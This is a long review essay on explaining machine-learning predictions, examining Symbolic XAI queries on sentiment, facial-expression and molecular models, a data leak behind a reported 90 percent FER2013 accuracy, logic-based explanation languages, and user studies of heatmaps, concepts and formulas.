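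Eyebrows pose a similar problem. They fall in "rest" if the eye region follows the outline of the eyes, and in "eyes" if the region is larger. According to the study of FER2013 with EfficientNetB2, sad and neutral faces differ subtly in the angle of the eyebrows and the curve of the mouth, and small images often lose these details. So moving the border of the eye region up a few pixels could change the finding that "eyes" matter for sadness. Anyone reporting such a finding could enlarge and shrink each region slightly and give the range of scores.

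Psychologists divide expressions more finely. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) traces their method to Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, whose Facial Action Coding System describes a face by measurable "action units", such as raised cheeks or pulled-up lip corners. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues) uses these units to explain a classifier's output. An action unit describes what a part of the face is doing. A region gives only a location, so the query mouth ∧ ¬eyes has the same form whether or not the mouth is smiling.

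### Painting over the mouth

Face masks, glasses, hair and hands make expression recognition less reliable, according to Georgiou and colleagues. Schnake and colleagues therefore tested whether queries on an intact photo can predict how well the classifier will perform when part of the face is hidden.

They computed the relevance of ¬mouth on the original photo. Then they painted over the mouth with an inpainting program, which fills a gap using the surrounding image, and ran the classifier on the altered photo. They did the same for the eyes. For both regions, the relevance on the original photo correlated with the classifier's score on the altered one.

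Like the word-removal test, this test would be circular if the interaction terms came from masking. They probably came from LRP, because Schnake and colleagues used LRP for the face whose terms they list, and they present the preview as a way to avoid altering the photo. If so, the correlation is evidence for the LRP walks.

The correlation is weaker evidence that the preview can predict failures. Suppose the preview predicts that the correct class will score 5, 4 and 3 on three altered photos, but the classifier gives it 2, 1 and 0. The correlation is perfect, but if another class scores 2.5 on each photo, the classifier gets all three wrong when the predicted scores implied that it would get all three right. To predict failures, a developer needs the relevance of ¬mouth for all seven classes, and then has to count how often the class predicted to score highest is the one that does.

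The correlation may also have little to do with the mouth. Photos with a very clear expression probably score high both before and after the mouth is painted over. If three intact photos score 8, 6 and 4, and painting over the mouth lowers each score by 2 points, the intact scores alone predict the altered ones perfectly. A stricter test would compare the predicted drop, A(mouth), with the actual drop for each photo.

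The query ¬mouth can also be compared with a plain LRP heatmap, whose scores for all patches outside the mouth add up to another prediction for the altered photo. This sum includes walks that start outside the mouth and later pass through it, which the query leaves out. If the query predicted the scores of altered photos better, it would have a clear advantage over the heatmap.

#### From paint to real masks

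A hygienic mask covers the nose, chin and much of the cheeks as well as the mouth. The user can account for this by including all those patches in the query's hidden region. But a mask also adds something to the photo, and no query about the original photo can show the effect of that addition. For example, the classifier could mistake a white mask for bared teeth.

Schnake and colleagues object to testing robustness with solid black or white patches because the patches' sharp edges look unnatural. Inpainting partly avoids this problem. However, a developer who trusts inpainted photos enough to check the preview against them could get the answer directly by running the classifier on those photos, which takes one extra run per photo. The preview would be more useful where nobody can fill the gap realistically, but it would also be hardest to check there.

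### Where the 90 percent comes from

Schnake and colleagues report that the classifier is about 90 percent accurate on FER2013, which is surprisingly high. *Challenges in Representation Learning* reports a small experiment in which Ian Goodfellow estimated human accuracy on the dataset at 65 percent, give or take 5, and *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* found 58.2 percent on a sample of 500 faces. Another ViT-Base trained on FER2013 reached 71 percent on test photos, according to its *Vision Transformer (ViT) for Facial Expression Recognition Model Card*. The best result in the comparison by *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) is 79.79 percent.

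The model card for the classifier that Schnake and colleagues used, *facial emotions image detection*, shows an accuracy of 90.92 percent on 25,170 images, with about 3,596 images in each class. The official test set has only 3,589 photos. *Facial Expression Recognition using Deep Learning* (2020) lists only 547 photos of disgust in the whole dataset, so most of the 3,596 disgust images in the test must be copies.

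In *Data leakage after using RandomOverSampler*, Hugging Face user litvan spotted the cause in the developer's code. The code copied photos at random until every class had 8,989, the size of the largest class, "happy", and then set aside 40 percent of the images for testing. The numbers fit, since 40 percent of seven classes of 8,989 photos is 25,169.2. Copies of the same photo could therefore land in both the training and the test data.

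Each disgust photo appeared about 16 times on average, so almost every disgust photo in the test data also had a copy in the training data. The classifier recognised 100 percent of the disgust test photos. By the same calculation, about 40 percent of the sad test photos had a copy in the training data. The classifier recognised 94 percent of the happy photos, and this result is more believable because the code made no copies of them.

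The developer agreed that copying images before splitting the data often causes leaks, but replied that random rotations and changes of sharpness during training reduce the problem. These changes make it harder for the classifier to memorise exact pixels, but it has still seen the same face with the same label.

These copies may not explain the whole figure. About half of the test images would have had a copy in training. Even if the classifier got all of those right, it would still have needed to get about 82 percent of the others right, slightly more than the best result that *ExpressNet-MoE* lists. The classifier may be unusually good, or there may be other leaks. The people who checked FER2013 removed only some of its duplicate photos.

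The leak also affects the explanations. The developer's code mixed the official test photos with the others, so a happy photo from the official test set had a 60 percent chance of ending up in the training data, and a sad one about 70 percent. A classifier that has memorised a photo could recognise it by the hair or the background, which would give "rest" a large term and help the classifier keep its prediction when the mouth is painted over. Retraining the model on the official training photos and explaining only its predictions on the test photos would show how much of the role of "rest" comes from memorisation.

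## What does knowledge of a field add to an explanation, and how can it mislead?

The regions "eyes", "mouth" and "rest" came from people's knowledge of faces, not from the classifier. The same knowledge led Schnake and colleagues to ask about the mouth without the eyes and to find the answer reasonable. Knowledge of a field can therefore help people choose the units of an explanation, decide which formula to ask about, and judge the answer. At each of these steps, it can also lead them to accept a false result because it looks right.

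### Choosing the units

With the made-up scores for "not good", the Shapley values of the separate words are −3 and +1. If we treat the phrase as one unit, its value is −2. Someone who knows that the two words belong together can thus get a sensible heatmap without any formula. But the heatmap no longer shows how the classifier combines the words, because the interaction term is now part of the unit's single score.

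*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose such units themselves. The tool divides a prompt into words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can then split off any phrase. It creates shortened prompts by removing some of the units, asks the language model for ten answers to each, and counts how many answers meet a condition such as containing "no". It uses these counts to estimate a Shapley value for each unit.

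Ten people, six of whom had worked with machine learning, used the tool to explain answers to five kinds of task, from sentiment analysis to questions about long articles. Four machine-learning experts then looked at ten sets of three explanations and picked the most helpful in each. Each set contained one explanation from a participant and one from each of two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. MExGen starts with large blocks of text and repeatedly subdivides only the highest-scoring block.

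The experts preferred the human groupings in 64 percent of comparisons, MExGen's in 28 percent and PartitionSHAP's in 8 percent. The human groupings did best, at 75 percent, on questions that require combining several facts. They only tied with PartitionSHAP on prompts with deliberate errors.

If the experts had no preference, each method would win about a third of the time, so 64 percent is a clear lead. But four people judging ten sets can give at most 40 votes, and several votes concern the same explanation. The experts also chose what seemed most informative to them, without knowing how the model had reached its answer. The result is good evidence that people like units that follow the meaning of a text, but not that such units describe the model better.

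Boyle and colleagues added a fidelity score to limit this risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The score comes from a removal test like the one for the sentiment classifier. The tool plots the change in the model's answer against the share of words removed, because otherwise a user could improve the score just by making the groups larger. They acknowledge that the check is partly circular, since both the explanation and the score come from removing text.

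The paper's own worked example shows why a high fidelity score isn't enough. GPT-4o mini correctly answered no when asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. A sentence-level heatmap highlighted the two relevant sentences, but the user wanted to know whether the model had recognized that tartare was the only dish. After the user split the sentences into phrases, the expected phrases received high scores and fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The user concluded that the model had reasoned correctly.

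That conclusion goes too far because, as with the toy models, a Shapley heatmap looks the same whether the model requires both facts to answer "no" or either one is enough. Only a model that requires both has to connect the menu with the customer. The query "only tartare ∧ no raw meat" would separate the two cases. Well-chosen units made this query easy to write, but the user relied on the heatmap and didn't run it.

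### Choosing the question

Specialists often want to know something more definite than how much a feature contributed. A lawyer may ask whether a fact was necessary for a decision, and a bank customer may ask what would have to change. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal language for such questions. Like a database query language, it lets users state what they want to find without writing a new program each time.

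Suppose a classifier approves a loan if the applicant has an income and also has either a guarantor or both savings and a clean credit record. One applicant has all four. The language can express these questions, among others:

| Question | Name of the explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts are enough for approval, with none to spare? | Abductive explanation | income and guarantor; or income, savings and clean record |
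| Which of these sets is smallest? | Minimum abductive explanation | income and guarantor |
| Which changes are enough for a refusal, with none to spare? | Contrastive explanation | income; or guarantor and savings; or guarantor and clean record |
| Which facts are in every abductive explanation? | Necessary feature | income |
| Which facts are in at least one? | Relevant feature | all four |

The language works with partial inputs, which fix some features and leave the others open. A partial input y is sufficient for the decision on a full input x if y is part of x and every way of filling in the open features leads to the same decision. An abductive explanation must also contain nothing superfluous:

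abductive(x, y) = sufficient(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬sufficient(x, z))

The second half means that no smaller part z of y is sufficient. The logical formula defines the kind of explanation the user wants, whereas a query in Symbolic XAI specifies particular features and returns a number. The two can give different impressions. For example, the guarantor's occlusion score is 0 because the savings and the clean record would secure the loan anyway, but the guarantor belongs to the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval.

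Arenas and colleagues argue that no single notion of explanation suits all users, so knowledge of the field helps users decide what to ask. Someone who knows discrimination law, for example, would ask whether an applicant's postcode is a necessary feature. Users can express that question in the logical language, but they have to think of it themselves.

The method currently works only when both the features and the model's output are yes or no, which excludes logits and the energy of a molecule. Its guarantees on computing time apply only to models for which a program can quickly check whether all completions of a partial input get the same answer. Decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit meet this condition, but neural networks in general don't.

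Checking a proposed explanation can be hard even for decision trees, although a fixed question needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. Being able to check an explanation doesn't guarantee an efficient way to find one, so Arenas and colleagues define a second language, Opt-FOIL, for finding the best explanation under a chosen ordering, such as the one with the fewest features. The number of solver calls this takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the input.

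Sufficiency is also hard to meet because the completions include cases that never occur. If a model gives a strange answer for a retired four-year-old, an abductive explanation may have to include age just to rule that case out. Someone who knows the field could list the impossible combinations and get shorter explanations.

### Physics as a standard

Chemistry offers a better test of formulas than the text and face experiments because we have some idea from physics of what the answer should be. Schnake and colleagues studied malondialdehyde, a small molecule in which a hydrogen nucleus, or proton, can move from one oxygen atom to the other. They trained a neural network called SchNet to predict the molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, then applied queries to the predictions as the proton moved.

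Interaction terms correspond to the terms of the many-body expansion, which splits a molecule's energy into contributions from single atoms, pairs and larger groups. A formula such as "oxygen ∧ hydrogen" therefore has a physical counterpart, unlike "mouth ∧ ¬eyes".

As a standard, Schnake and colleagues used the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the energy between two atoms at distance u:

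V(u) = V₀ × [ (u₀/u)¹² − 2(u₀/u)⁶ ]

The energy is lowest, at −V₀, when the atoms are u₀ apart. With the study's values, V₀ = 1 and u₀ = 1.04 ångströms, the energy rises from −1 at that distance to about −0.15 at 1.6 ångströms. So as the proton moves from the left oxygen toward the right one, the energy of its pair with the left oxygen should rise and that of its pair with the right oxygen should fall.

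The relevance of oxygen ∧ hydrogen followed this pattern for both oxygen atoms, with a strong linear correlation. The relevance of each oxygen atom alone correlated at most weakly with the potential.

A score for the atom alone can hide the pattern because it adds the atom's relevance with hydrogen to its relevance without hydrogen, just as the mouth's score did with and without the eyes. If the first part rises by 0.85 while the second falls by 0.85, the total does not change. Something like this may happen in the molecule, at least in part. As the proton leaves the left oxygen, that oxygen's single bond with the neighbouring carbon becomes a double bond. The relevance of oxygen ∧ carbon fell slightly over the same period.

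Physics is a firmer standard than annotators' opinions. The potential doesn't depend on whom we ask or how much context they see, whereas people rate a phrase differently in isolation and in a review, and even the legal experts disagreed about some facts. The potential also predicts a whole curve, so a relevance that rises at the wrong moment contradicts it, while annotators who expect a word to be positive can accept almost any positive score.

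The Lennard-Jones potential is a less firm standard than physics in general. It mainly describes atoms that aren't chemically bonded, but here it represents a bond that breaks and forms. The value of u₀ came from a simulation with the same SchNet model, so the standard isn't fully independent of the model being tested. This probably matters little, since the value, 1.04 ångströms, is close to the usual length of such a bond. Fixing V₀ at 1 does no harm, because rescaling a curve doesn't change its correlation with another.

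A bigger concern is that any relevance that rises as the atoms separate will correlate with the potential, because the potential also mostly rises over the distances that matter here. SchNet calculates energies from the distances between atoms, so even an untrained SchNet might produce a relevance that changes smoothly with distance. Repeating the analysis with random weights would show how much of the match comes from training.

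Quantum chemistry could provide a more exact standard, since it can calculate the energy of each pair directly. But a mismatch between an explanation and those energies would be hard to interpret, because a faithful explanation will disagree with physics if the model itself does. SchNet learned from whole molecules, so it could predict the right total of −3 by assigning −1 to one pair and −2 to another when the true values are −2 and −1.

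### Marker genes and their context

Biologists recognise types of cell by marker genes, which are especially active in some types. Two closely related types may share a marker, so that gene helps to tell them apart only in combination with others. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used queries to check whether two large models of gene activity reflect this. One, Cell2Sentence, is a language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active gene first. The other, scGPT, receives each gene's name and activity.

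One experiment covered four pairs of T-cell subtypes, each pair sharing two markers, and measured how relevant those markers were to the difference between the two subtypes' logits. The query S measured the relevance of the shared markers S in the whole cell, while the query S ∧ ¬O excluded every interaction with the other inputs O. With S ∧ ¬O, the relevance stayed near zero for all four pairs. With S, it varied much more and often favoured one subtype. For example, the markers CCL5 and GZMA favoured the subtype in which they appear more often in the input.

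This is what biologists would expect, but the value near zero may have another cause. Both classifiers predict from a single summary position, so every LRP walk ends there. If O includes that position, no walk can satisfy S ∧ ¬O, and the relevance is zero whatever the model has learned. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define O as the remaining "tokens" in one place and as the other "genes" in another, so it is unclear whether O includes the summary position. Even if it doesn't, any two genes out of a thousand might have little relevance on their own. Running the same queries on random pairs of genes would show whether the low relevance is specific to shared markers.

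Another part of the study had a better control, a simple ranking of genes by activity. LRP scores ranked known markers far higher than this control did, so the models weren't just relying on the most active genes. For blood-cell subtypes, the match with known markers was also closer when the prediction was correct. However, the test counts every gene outside the list of known markers as wrong, so it would penalise an accurate explanation if a model used a real marker that biologists haven't catalogued.

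### An impressive match that wasn't specific

The same study gives a direct example of how expert knowledge can mislead. Some genes regulate others, and biologists usually know only a few of these links. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore simulated cells with 128 genes and a known regulatory network, and trained a model to predict the effects of disturbing one gene. They checked whether LRP explanations of these predictions pointed to the disturbed gene's direct targets.

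To imitate a biologist with partial knowledge, the researchers took the six genes that responded most strongly to each disturbance and revealed only which of these were direct targets. The explanations recovered the known links much better than they recovered random targets or sets of targets shuffled among the disturbances. A biologist could easily have concluded that the model had learned the regulatory network.

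The researchers then rewired the network at random, keeping the number of links into and out of each gene the same. The explanations matched the true links no better than the rewired ones. They contained genes that respond strongly, and the known targets came from that group, but nothing in them separated direct targets from other strongly responding genes.

When the researchers used all the links as the standard, one type of LRP score did match the true network better than it matched any of the 999 rewired versions, though only modestly. So the model's explanations contained some information about regulation, but the partial standard couldn't reveal it. Specialists usually have only partial knowledge, and they tend to know most about the strongest effects, which a model can pick up without learning the mechanism.

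### Finding what one expects

A user who asks only expected questions can miss the main reason for a prediction. For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, a query about the horse alone returns a relevance of +1. This fits the expectation that horses count towards "horse" and doesn't reveal the tag. The complementary query, A(¬horse) = 5, needs no extra run, and reporting both results would show that 5 of the 6 points of relevance come from something other than the horse.

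Expected answers are also easy to rationalise. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns of hindsight bias, in which people who have seen an explanation wrongly believe they could have predicted the output. It adds that convincing but poorly chosen explanations can lead people to follow a flawed output. Users can reduce hindsight bias by writing down the expected relevance before running the query, especially if they also write down which result would count against the model.

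*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, considers the four combinations of a correct or flawed model with a correct or flawed explanation. It says that someone who judges by plausibility reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. That may be too pessimistic, because an implausible heatmap can correctly alert a developer to a flawed model, as the one highlighting a copyright tag did. The review also notes that developers are especially prone to confirmation bias when they evaluate their own systems.

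An explanation can be correct about the subject and still misdescribe the model. In interviews reported in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), an AI expert pointed out that a text generator may add a true fact that played no part in the classification. For example, it could explain a cell's classification by naming a real marker gene that the classifier ignored. A biologist checking the text would find no error. The study therefore distinguishes between whether an explanation is meaningful to the user, factually true, valid in the field, and faithful to the model.

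A more general check doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-scan study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes applying the same explanation method to randomised networks. The researcher scores every explanation in the same way and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

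With 99 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 0.01. A small p means that an untrained network would rarely produce such a good explanation, but the explanation can still be wrong. In the gene study, LRP explanations of the trained model recovered more known links than those of untrained models, which shows that the model learned something. But the explanations failed the comparison with rewired networks, which tests whether the model learned the links in question.

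### How much does an automatic search help?

Supporters of Symbolic XAI can reply that its automatic search needs no query chosen in advance. This is a real advantage, because the search can return a formula that nobody expected. In a simple version of this search, the chemistry study by Schnake and colleagues compared all combinations of up to four atoms by how much their relevance changed during the reaction. Malondialdehyde has nine atoms, which makes 246 combinations of two to four, and pairs of oxygen and hydrogen showed the largest changes. This result is more convincing than a high relevance for a pair chosen beforehand.

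But people still decide what the search can find by defining the features and choosing the inputs. A search over "horse" and "background" can't return "copyright tag", although a high relevance for "background" would be a useful hint. In the text experiment, Schnake and colleagues chose "A but B" sentences so that they could interpret the results, but a classifier without any rule for "but" could have produced the same winning formulas.

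The search also always returns a formula that best fits the interaction terms, even if the network's weights are random. Under the restrictions used for text, a ten-word sentence still allows nearly 16,000 formulas if each group of words can be either present or absent. With so many candidates, the best-fitting one may well look like a rule of grammar by chance. Running the same search on randomised networks would show how good a fit to expect by chance. If the formula from the trained model fits no better, its resemblance to a rule of grammar is not evidence that the model learned that rule.

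## Do people understand a model better from concepts and rules than from heatmaps?

Schnake and colleagues use the words "human understandable" in their paper's title and want explanations that match people's intuitions about how to solve a problem. Their experiments on text, faces and molecules don't test whether they succeeded. They compared formulas with annotators' labels, altered inputs and a potential from physics, but didn't ask anyone to read a formula and predict what the model would do next. Other researchers have run user studies, mostly on heatmaps and concepts (properties that people can name, such as "wing" or "smile") and occasionally on formulas.

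### What counts as understanding a model?

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the field still has no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. Some experimenters ask people which explanation they prefer or how much they trust the model. Others test whether people can predict the model's output on new inputs, or whether a person and a model together make better decisions.

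An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose one user of the horse classifier sees a misleading heatmap that outlines the horse, and another sees a faithful one that highlights the copyright tag. The first user will probably like the explanation more and trust the classifier more. The second will be better at predicting that the classifier will miss a horse in a photo without the tag. But if nearly every photo of a horse has the tag, the second user could label more photos wrongly by overruling a classifier that is usually right.

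Asking people to predict a model's outputs comes closest to measuring whether they know how it behaves, but the test needs inputs on which the model does something people wouldn't expect. Anyone who reads English can guess, without seeing an explanation, that a good sentiment classifier will rate "not bad" as positive.

### Learning to predict an image classifier

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested in *VisionLogic* how well people could predict a model's answers. They recruited 531 people online, of whom 465 passed the screening. The procedure comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Julien Colin and colleagues, 2022). Participants studied images together with the model's answers and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without seeing explanations. There were three rounds, with 5, 10 and 15 images to study and seven test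 questions in each round. Participants could look back at the study images during the test.

One group saw no explanations, and a control group saw saliency maps, a kind of heatmap. The other three groups saw image regions chosen by ACE, CRAFT or VisionLogic. All three methods look for recurring visual concepts inside a network, and VisionLogic also checks that blurring a region switches off the internal feature the region is meant to explain.

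Each of the three tasks had different participants. The husky and wolf task tested whether people could detect a bias in the model. The otter and beaver task tested whether they could find a strategy that isn't obvious to untrained observers, and the kit fox and red fox task tested whether they understood the model's failures. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

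| Shown with the model's answers | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Saliency maps | 63% | 89% | 80% |
| ACE | 69% | 86% | 80% |
| CRAFT | 61% | 89% | 78% |
| VisionLogic | 85% | 98% | 84% |

On huskies and wolves, the group that saw VisionLogic's explanations scored 17 points higher than the group without explanations, a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. It did significantly better than each of the other four groups. By the last round, its members were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people who saw only the model's answers.

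VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT on otters and beavers, but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16). That result is only weak evidence against a benefit, because the VisionLogic group had just 18 people and the group without explanations was already right about nine times out of ten. Also, without the strict correction for ten comparisons, the p-value would be about 0.016.

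No explanation method did better than the model's answers alone on the fox task, and the differences between the groups were not significant overall (p = 0.058). This is disappointing because the task was about the model's failures, which users most need to understand to decide when to overrule a model.

Concepts alone can't explain VisionLogic's advantage with the huskies and wolves. ACE and CRAFT also use concepts, but people who used them scored at most a point higher than people without explanations in every task. Geng and colleagues showed the output of all three methods as boxes on the image, so VisionLogic probably did better because it chose better regions.

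VisionLogic also did much better than the saliency maps on this task, but it isn't clear what those maps showed. Geng and colleagues call them "bottom-up saliency maps", which vision researchers normally use to mean maps of the parts of a picture that catch the eye, regardless of how a model uses them, but the method they cite computes maps from a model's own gradients. If the maps only showed what catches the eye, they contained no information about the model, and we can't conclude much about heatmaps as explanations from VisionLogic's better result.

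VisionLogic also expresses its explanations as logical statements about internal features, but the participants never saw these statements, and the boxes they saw had no names. Someone looking at a box around a wolf has to work out whether the model is responding to the ears, the fur or the snow behind them. So the experiment shows that well-chosen regions can help people predict a model's behavior, but it doesn't test whether named concepts or rules help.

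### Card players and doctors

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) showed people named concepts in two experiments, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They used concept bottleneck models, which first predict how likely each concept on a list is to be present in an image and then predict the label from those values alone. Users could change a concept's value with a slider, called an intervention, and see whether the label changed.

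In the larger experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. In every game but the first, a model suggested moves based on the cards. Its concepts included the sum of the player's cards and whether the player had an ace that counted as 11. Half of the participants used a model that chose the recommended move 99 percent of the time in testing. The other half used a deliberately weakened model that did so 81 percent of the time.

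Seeing the concepts seems to have helped people play better:

| Shown to the player | Correct moves, accurate model | Correct moves, weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The p-value for this improvement is 0.042, but it comes from a one-tailed test, which detects only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Furby and colleagues also ran many other tests, so this is modest evidence that named concepts help.

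The sliders did not significantly improve play. Players chose the model's first suggestion about 77 percent of the time whether or not they used the sliders. Furby and colleagues measured 87 percent agreement with the sliders and 77 percent without, but they also counted a player as agreeing if the move matched a suggestion the model made after the player had changed the concepts. A player who wanted to stand could therefore move the sliders until the model's suggestion changed to "stand", and would count as agreeing with the model.

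Adjusting the sliders rarely changed the model's output. In blackjack, 29 of the 243 interventions changed the suggested move. In a second experiment, in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions, 14 of 93 changed the model's label. The doctors' changes often made the list of concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. People could see which concepts the model had detected, but not how it combined them.

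A formula could fill this gap by showing how concepts combine. Under the usual blackjack strategy, a player whose cards add up to 17 stops drawing unless one of them is an ace that counts as 11. The concept list shows the sum and the ace separately, so it doesn't show that the ace reverses the decision at 17. Players had to discover this by moving sliders, and Furby and colleagues didn't test a version that displayed the rule.

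#### What did heatmaps add?

In the skin study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images. All of them had concepts and sliders, and six also saw saliency maps for the model's concept predictions. Those with maps made 49 correct diagnoses out of 60, and those without made 45 (p = 0.09, again from a one-tailed test). With six people in each group, two or three unusually good dermatologists could easily produce this difference.

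In blackjack, among people who had sliders but didn't use them, those with maps made more correct moves with the weakened model (84 percent against 76) and fewer with the accurate one (83 percent against 87). Each group was small, and the differences could be due to chance.

No group saw heatmaps without concepts, so the study can test whether adding heatmaps to concepts helps, but not which of the two works better.

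#### Ratings of explanations nobody saw

After playing, participants rated how well they had understood the explanations and whether the explanations had helped them understand causes. Those who had used the accurate model without explanations gave an average rating of 0.74 out of 1. Groups with explanations gave similar ratings. The highest was 0.78, from players who saw concepts alongside the accurate model's moves.

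With no explanation to rate, people may have rated the suggested moves or the whole experience of playing. A questionnaire that produces similar scores with and without explanations is a poor test of whether concepts improve understanding. Furby and colleagues' comparison of actual moves is much more informative.

### Easier to use, quicker to read

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied how people use heatmap, concept and prototype explanations in a bird identification task. The concept explanations showed a bar for each named concept, such as "wing". The prototype explanations compared parts of the photo with important image regions learned from training photos. Each kind came in a static form and three interactive ones: a slider that hid less important items, labels that appeared when the user pointed at something, and menus for editing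 the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue.

The 24 participants, who had varying experience with birds and machine learning, tried all 12 combinations. They preferred the pop-up labels to the static version, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four forms. The study compared ways of presenting an explanation, so it doesn't show whether concepts are better than heatmaps. The explanations were also mock-ups, which the researchers made to control the presentation. Participants had to name the parts of the bird that the explanation showed as most and least important, which tests whether they could read the explanation.

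Sixteen of the 24 participants found the static concept explanations confusing, even though these used ordinary words. Some of the confusion came from a line through concepts that did not appear in the photo. One participant understood the line only after editing the bird and watching the bars change. The line means much the same as ¬ in a formula, so people may also need help with formulas that mention absent features.

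How people used the editing menus matters even more for formulas. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one part of the bird and put it back before changing another. Eleven participants struggled to separate the effects of several edits, and one said that "it's hard to reason about the combination of influences". Panigrahi and colleagues suggest preventing users from making more than one edit at a time.

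Changing one part at a time would make each effect clearer, but it would hide combinations. If a classifier recognises a species by either a red wing or a red crest, a user who changes one at a time on a bird with both will see no effect and conclude that neither matters. Occlusion scores lead to the same conclusion for the toy model that needs only one of two features. An interface could let users select two parts and show all four combinations in a small table, which would reveal the interaction while keeping the number of cases manageable.

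People may also understand concepts faster. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turned explanations of a facial-expression classifier into line drawings that emphasise movements such as a raised eyebrow. In the study, 176 people saw drawings, saliency maps and photos for 33 to 500 milliseconds and said which expression each picture conveyed. At 33 milliseconds, they matched the classifier's label more often with the drawings than with the original photos. More time did not improve their results with saliency maps. These maps appeared without the photo underneath, and participants in earlier interviews had found such maps unhelpful.

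But a plain outline of the facial features also did better than the photo at 33 milliseconds, even though it contains no information about the classifier's reasons. People can therefore recognise a label quickly from a picture that doesn't explain the classifier's prediction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their task from asking people to predict what a model will do.

### Can people read the formulas?

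In La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, people saw logical formulas that each describe what a single neuron in an image network responds to. For example, "(cat AND white) OR dog" describes a neuron that responds to white cats and to dogs. Each formula could contain at most three concepts.

The 100 participants came from a pool of online workers with proven skills in evaluating AI. Each answered 30 questions about formulas from three methods. They rated, from 1 for "none" to 5 for "all", how many concepts in a formula appeared in the image regions that activated the neuron, how many had the right level of detail, and how many were relevant to the network's task. The new method, which lets users supply their own list of concepts, did especially well on relevance for a bird classifier:

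| Method | Appear in the regions | Right level of detail | Relevant to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts labelled by people in another dataset | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Fixed list of concepts | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Concepts chosen by the user | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

All three methods produce formulas, so these ratings compare the vocabularies used in the formulas. People understandably found the names of bird parts and species more relevant to a bird classifier than "pool table", which one of the other methods sometimes returned.

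The ratings depend on how many of a formula's concepts participants see, regardless of how the formula connects them, so they don't test whether people understood the logic. "Cat AND white" and "cat OR white" contain the same two concepts and would get the same score. Participants who followed the instructions literally would also mark down a correct use of "not". If a neuron responds to cats except when a car is present, "cat AND NOT car" is a good description, but a participant who sees no car in the highlighted regions would count only one of the two concepts as present.

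People also gave surprisingly high ratings to explanations that contained little information. The method with a fixed list included "bird" in every formula for the bird classifier, often as the only concept. It scored 3.22 for level of detail, almost the same as the new method's 3.27, although many of the highlighted regions showed only a head or a wing. La Rosa and Gilpin think participants hesitated to give the lowest score to a word that was only slightly too general. When an explanation had a single concept, participants had to choose between "none" and "all", and they tended to choose "all". A method could therefore get better ratings by producing shorter, less informative formulas.

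La Rosa and Gilpin write that the complexity of their formulas and the need to know the model's task well limit who can take part in a study like theirs. Some participants would have liked more detailed instructions, even though they had experience in evaluating AI. La Rosa and Gilpin think that, for now, these explanations are useful only to researchers and developers directly involved in training the model.

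That is a serious limitation for explanations meant to be easier to understand, although it is based on the researchers' judgement rather than a measurement. The subject adds to the difficulty, because users can see why the reason for a loan decision matters but have little reason to care what neuron 19 responds to. Formulas about predictions may be easier to follow than formulas of the same length about neurons.

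An explanation's length probably matters too. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divide understanding an explanation into three steps: perceiving its parts, working out what it means and drawing conclusions about the model. They illustrate the second step with decision trees, saying that a tree with at most five layers is easy to follow, while one with more than twenty nested branches overwhelms the reader. But their experiment varied only the colours of heatmaps, so it did not test these illustrative numbers.

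Furby and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts. Formulas probably have to contain far fewer, because a reader can skim a list of concepts and stop after the most important ones, but missing a single negation sign (¬) can reverse the meaning of a formula.

Logical notation can make an explanation hard to read for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, "exactly one of A and B" becomes a hard-to-read nested formula when written with only "and" and "not". A tool can compute with the symbols and show users plain English. Any test of whether people understand formulas should include a plain-English version, because otherwise it may only measure their familiarity with logical notation.

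### What happens when the model is wrong?

An explanation can harm users by making them more willing to accept a wrong answer. Labarta and colleagues showed 455 online workers 16 images with heatmaps and asked whether the model's prediction for each was correct. The workers were right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 73 percent.

Participants also tended to accept the model's predictions. If "correct" counts as the positive answer, the reported rates mean that they accepted 70 percent of its correct predictions and 67 percent of its wrong ones.

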